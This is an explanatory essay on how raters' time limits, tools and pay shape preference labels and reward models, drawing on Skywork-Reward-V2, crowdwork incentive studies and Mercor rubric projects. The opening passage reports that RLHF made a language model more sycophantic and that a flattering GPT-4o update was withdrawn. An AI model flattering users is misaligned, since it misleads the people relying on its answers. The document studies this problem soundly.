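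Optimisation therefore amplifies good preferences as well as bad ones, and in this test correction had the advantage on most questions. Even so, a language model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This problem differs from a short task timer, but it shows that the effects of such preferences can reach the public.

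Random carelessness can make matters worse too, because it weakens strong judgments more than mild ones. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with the user half the time on each of ten questions. On nine, 56% of careful raters prefer the agreeable answer, and on the tenth, only 5% do because the user's claim is absurd. The strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so the reward model scores correction 0.08 higher on average. If 40% of the labels become coin flips, it scores agreement 0.01 higher on average. The higher-scoring answer in each pair stays the same, but light optimisation would now make the chatbot slightly more agreeable overall.

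A stronger drift penalty limits the damage from a shared error, but it also limits what the chatbot learns from the raters' sound judgments. Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific remedy: subtracting just enough from the score of agreeable answers to keep training from making them more common. The deduction applies only when the user's belief is false, so a person or program still has to check the belief.

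## What happens when raters get more time, tools or pay

Collecting more labels does not cancel errors that hurried raters share, so a developer that wants fewer of these errors has to get more of the raters to check the answers. It can give raters better tools, more pay or more time, or hire people who already know the subject. Researchers have directly measured how tools for raters affect a reward model. The experiments on pay mostly used other kinds of online work, and there is even less evidence on time limits.

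### Search engines and AI assistants

Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of having people check preference pairs. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on standard benchmarks, had raters check pairs from public datasets, and retrained the model with the results.

In the simplest version, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also received guidance written by language models for each pair. This guidance described the type of task, whether the task had an objective answer, how controversial it was, which qualities the user probably wanted and how to choose between the answers. The full protocol added tools and rules for using them. Raters had to search the web when a task involved facts, and had an AI assistant run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.

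| What the raters had | Benchmark average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this round | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search, AI assistants and rules for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people rated pairs in all three versions, with a different set each time so that they could not rely on memory. Each set had a similar mix of tasks. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

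That spread roughly shows how much the choice of pairs could matter. The 0.4 points from reading alone may not be a real effect, and the guidance added only another 0.7. The full protocol added a further 2.1, which is too much for differences between the sets to explain. If the raters worked through the versions in this order, practice may also have helped.

The experiment did not vary time or pay separately. Raters who have to search presumably take longer than raters who only read, so extra time may account for some of the gain. But no pair in the project took longer than five minutes, and some took ten seconds. One reason is that language models often checked in advance whether each reply to an objective question was correct, and raters had the results when they read the replies. Reviewing a chatbot's check of 20 claims might take two or three minutes instead of 20 minutes.

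So AI may account for part of the 3.2 points, but probably not all. In a related comparison, language models checking pairs on their own raised the score by 0.1, while people raised it by 2.3. Those models date from early 2025 and apparently could not search the web, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since.

The tools helped most on questions with facts to look up. When the researchers relabelled a set of verified pairs, people and AI together matched the verified label on 87% of objective questions, six percentage points more than people without AI. The difference on subjective questions was one point. This test slightly favours AI, because the people who made the verified labels had used it too.

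A vendor might not get the same result. Skywork had fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the paper's authors, and they discarded pairs they could not decide. They also prioritized pairs with a clear, objective answer. Thousands of raters on a piece rate might skip a compulsory search, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers often failed to notice dead links. And if all of them consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes. Skywork's researchers noticed strong biases in individual models, and combined the judgments of several when they used models as judges.

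### Higher rates and bonuses

In two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, because people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than people who were paid less.

Another possible reason is that a higher piece rate increases the income a rater loses by slowing down. A rater who goes from ten minutes a task to fifteen loses $6 an hour at $3 a task and $12 an hour at $6 a task, although the better-paid rater can more easily afford the loss.

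The form of payment mattered more than the amount in these experiments. A quota, which pays only for a completed batch of tasks, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality under some conditions. They had 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. They offered everyone 50 cents. One group could earn nothing more, another got an extra $1 regardless of quality, and another got the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. They also told half of each group that a single correction would guarantee the 50 cents.

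Among people without the guarantee, each bonus raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. The researchers think the unconditional bonus worked because workers on Mechanical Turk always fear that a client will reject their work, so a larger payment gives them more to lose. The results for people with the guarantee support this explanation. They found 1.5 fewer mistakes than people without it when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer with the unconditional bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper because not everybody earned it.

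The effect was modest, at about 6% of the planted mistakes, and only just statistically significant. In further experiments, a bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact pass mark made little difference. Bonuses also worked only on tasks where people who spent longer did better. Ho and colleagues suggest that clients test whether a task is of this kind before offering a bonus.

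Extra effort improves proofreading because every mistake is on the page and a second reading will find more of them. It probably also helps raters judge which answer is clearer. But when a comparison depends on whether a court case exists, rereading doesn't help, and a bonus can help only if the rater has the time and permission to search. This may be why the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no effect on people who did not know the accounting rules.

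To pay for quality, a vendor needs a way to measure it. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) found that people answered more accurately when their pay depended on predicting their colleagues' answers. In preference comparisons, such a bonus would discourage random clicking but, like any reward for agreement, would penalise a rater who catches an error that colleagues miss.

Cutting pay may do more harm than raising it does good. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of a bonus alone did not affect quality or effort, but when the bonus changed between two similar tasks, both rose or fell with it. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. Vendors that lower rates during a project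 might see the same drop in quality, although hourly pay for professional work is very different from bonuses of a few cents.

### Flat rates and time caps

In a review of annotation research, James concludes that a flat payment per item rewards speed and gives slow or careful annotators a very low effective wage. Bonuses can help if the criteria are clear, but relying on them too heavily can crowd out curiosity and other motives. Strict limits on viewing time lower performance and satisfaction. Very long sessions without breaks tire annotators and make them less consistent.

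James recommends setting an hourly rate based on observed completion times, paying more for complex items and avoiding excessive time caps. This is sensible advice, but a review of many different tasks can't establish how many minutes raters need to compare two chatbot answers. One of the studies behind the conclusion about viewing limits tested image classification, where people have nothing to look up. Observed completion times are also misleading if raters finish tasks off the clock, as some of Mercor's workers did.

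A direct test would be to give some raters five minutes and others thirty for the same pairs, then compare the reward models trained on each set of labels. Wen and colleagues used untimed judgments, but these are no substitute because the judges had not seen the full passages.

### Professionals who write the criteria

By 2026, AI companies were also buying rubric projects, which are slower and more expensive. In these projects, a professional writes a difficult prompt, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of criteria that a good answer must meet. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people did this. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. 凤凰网's account of Mercor is a Chinese translation of this feature, so the two count as one source.

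Dzieza reports that developers made the change because training on quick grades had produced chatbots that were "very good at sounding smart" but too unreliable to be useful. Rubrics are meant to give law, finance or advertising copy the kind of test that code already had. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. His company sells rubrics, but the argument is plausible because a quick comparison can verify so little.

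Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for the question about the blood pressure drug, and one criterion is that the answer gives a starting dose of 10 mg a day. A language model can then check any number of answers against that criterion. An answer that recommends 100 mg fails it, even if the answer is neatly formatted. The doctor looks up the dose once, and later graders don't need to know it.

Reusing a rubric can make an expert's time affordable. If a doctor takes three hours to write one at $100 an hour, it costs $300, as much as 120 five-minute comparisons at $30 an hour. If the developer then uses the rubric to score 1,000 answers during training, the doctor's work costs 30 cents an answer.

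A rubric writer does not have to judge an unfamiliar subject in a few minutes or reduce several judgments to one choice. The written criteria also let a reviewer see why an answer passed or failed. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) notes that companies use rubrics to teach and evaluate models.

Workers still face pressure to work fast, however. One worker's third Mercor project was nearly identical to her first, but she also had to find a prompt that the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. On another project, workers rushed to claim new tasks before they ran out. The retail specialist whose target time fell from eight hours to three and a half turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write a prompt that they would fail. She then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human, so a client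 paying for human expertise partly got a chatbot's.

People in the industry told Dzieza that the targets shrink because developers buy one batch of data, pause the project to see how the data affects their model, and come back with slightly different requirements. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's cost estimate is now too low, so it cuts pay or presses workers to speed up. Making the tasks longer doesn't solve this problem, because when the price is fixed and the instructions change, the vendor has the same reason to do this with a three-hour task as with a five-minute one.

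Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some of these jobs pay hundreds of dollars an hour, but they are still insecure. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpts, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" of changes. Professionals can also run out of things to teach the model. A linguist who had submitted three or four rubrics a week was lucky to manage one by late 2025, because the model had become so hard to defeat.

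A mistake in a rubric also affects more answers than a mistake in a comparison. If a hurried expert writes the wrong dose or forgets a dangerous interaction, the error affects every answer scored with that rubric. Having several experts review the rubric helps, but they may all overlook the same problem. James warns that a uniform group of experts can agree closely while reinforcing its members' biases, and says that pooled labels from non-experts are reliable enough for general tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

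### What $30,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $30,000 and pays $30 an hour for raters' time. This buys 1,000 hours, enough for 12,000 labels at five minutes each or 2,000 labels at thirty minutes each.

If haste only makes raters guess more often, the quick labels are usually the better purchase. When a share e of the labels is careful and the rest are coin flips, each label is worth about e² of a careful one. The 12,000 quick labels are worth more than 2,000 careful ones if at least 41% of the quick labels are careful. On clear pairs, that means about 30% of the quick labels are wrong, which is in the middle of the range Gao and colleagues gave for typical preference data. The quick labels can also cover six times as many prompts.

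The result is different if hurried raters make the same mistake. In the earlier example, raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time if they check and 30% of the time if they don't. If one rater in ten manages to check within five minutes, the correct answer gets 36% of the labels. If eight in ten manage to check within thirty minutes, its share rises to 78%.

| Effect of haste | 12,000 five-minute labels | 2,000 thirty-minute labels |
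|---|---|---|
| More guessing: half the quick labels are careful, all the slow ones are | Worth 3,000 careful labels | Worth 2,000 |
| More guessing: a third of the quick labels are careful, all the slow ones are | Worth about 1,300 careful labels | Worth 2,000 |
| Shared mistake: 10% check in five minutes, 80% in thirty | 36% favour the correct answer | 78% favour the correct answer |

With the shared mistake, another $30,000 would buy 12,000 more quick labels and leave the share at 36%.

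The slower labels are worth the extra money only if raters use the time to check the answers. If only a third of raters check when given thirty minutes, the correct answer gets 50% of the labels, and the developer has paid six times as much per label for a result that favors neither answer.

Most datasets contain both easy pairs and pairs that need checking, so a developer can split the budget between quick and slow labels. If one pair in ten gets thirty minutes and the rest get five, $30,000 pays for 7,200 quick labels and 800 slow ones. The slow labels should go to pairs whose answers differ on an important fact, and a language model could flag those pairs in advance.

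A pilot could help the developer find out which kind of error it has. If one group of raters spent five minutes on each of 300 pairs and another group spent thirty minutes on each of the same pairs, the work would take 175 hours and cost $5,250. Suppose the two groups disagree on 60 pairs. If the quick raters were only guessing, the slower raters should pick the longer answer in about half of those pairs, unless careful raters tend to prefer longer or shorter answers. If the slower raters pick the shorter answer in 45 of the 60, the quick raters probably share a bias towards length.

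### The case for cheap labels

Cheap labels may also reflect ordinary users' preferences better. Most people read a chatbot's answer quickly and don't check its sources, so a hurried rater may predict their satisfaction better than an expert who has half an hour.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some support for this. The researchers trained the same kind of reward model separately on dozens of public datasets. The model trained on votes by Chatbot Arena visitors was the best at predicting other visitors' votes, at 69.4%, compared with 65.5% for the model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. The Arena model had an advantage because its training votes and the test votes came from the same website. On the style test *RM-Bench*, it scored 58.4%, against 70.4% for the HelpSteer3 model. The two were nearly equal on a separate set of questions with verifiable answers.

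Raters can check answers carefully and still reflect users' tastes. Skywork's final model predicted 77.3% of the visitors' votes, although it had far more data to learn from. A user's satisfaction on first reading also doesn't fully measure what the user wants. Someone who liked a clear answer about medication would change their mind after learning that the dose was wrong.

A developer can also buy cheap labels and filter out the bad ones afterwards. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the reward model, while a filtered set of about 290,000 was enough to beat the best earlier open model. People who reviewed a sample of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one.

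But the filter relied on reward models trained on human-verified labels. When two older public reward models replaced them, people agreed with only 71% of the labels the filter kept and 60% of those it reversed. Skywork's reward model reached 74.5 points after eight rounds of filtering without human guidance, compared with 83.0 when verified examples guided the process. Language models had produced most of the public data, so these figures are weaker evidence of how well a filter would catch hurried people's mistakes.

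Cheap labels and careful ones work best together. Skywork's researchers suggest that a developer with $50,000 could spend half on 50,000 human-verified pairs, at 50 cents each, and half on about 500,000 labels from language models, which would use the verified pairs as examples. But at $30 an hour, 50 cents buys one minute of a rater's time, so the plan depends on much lower wages or on AI doing most of the checking.
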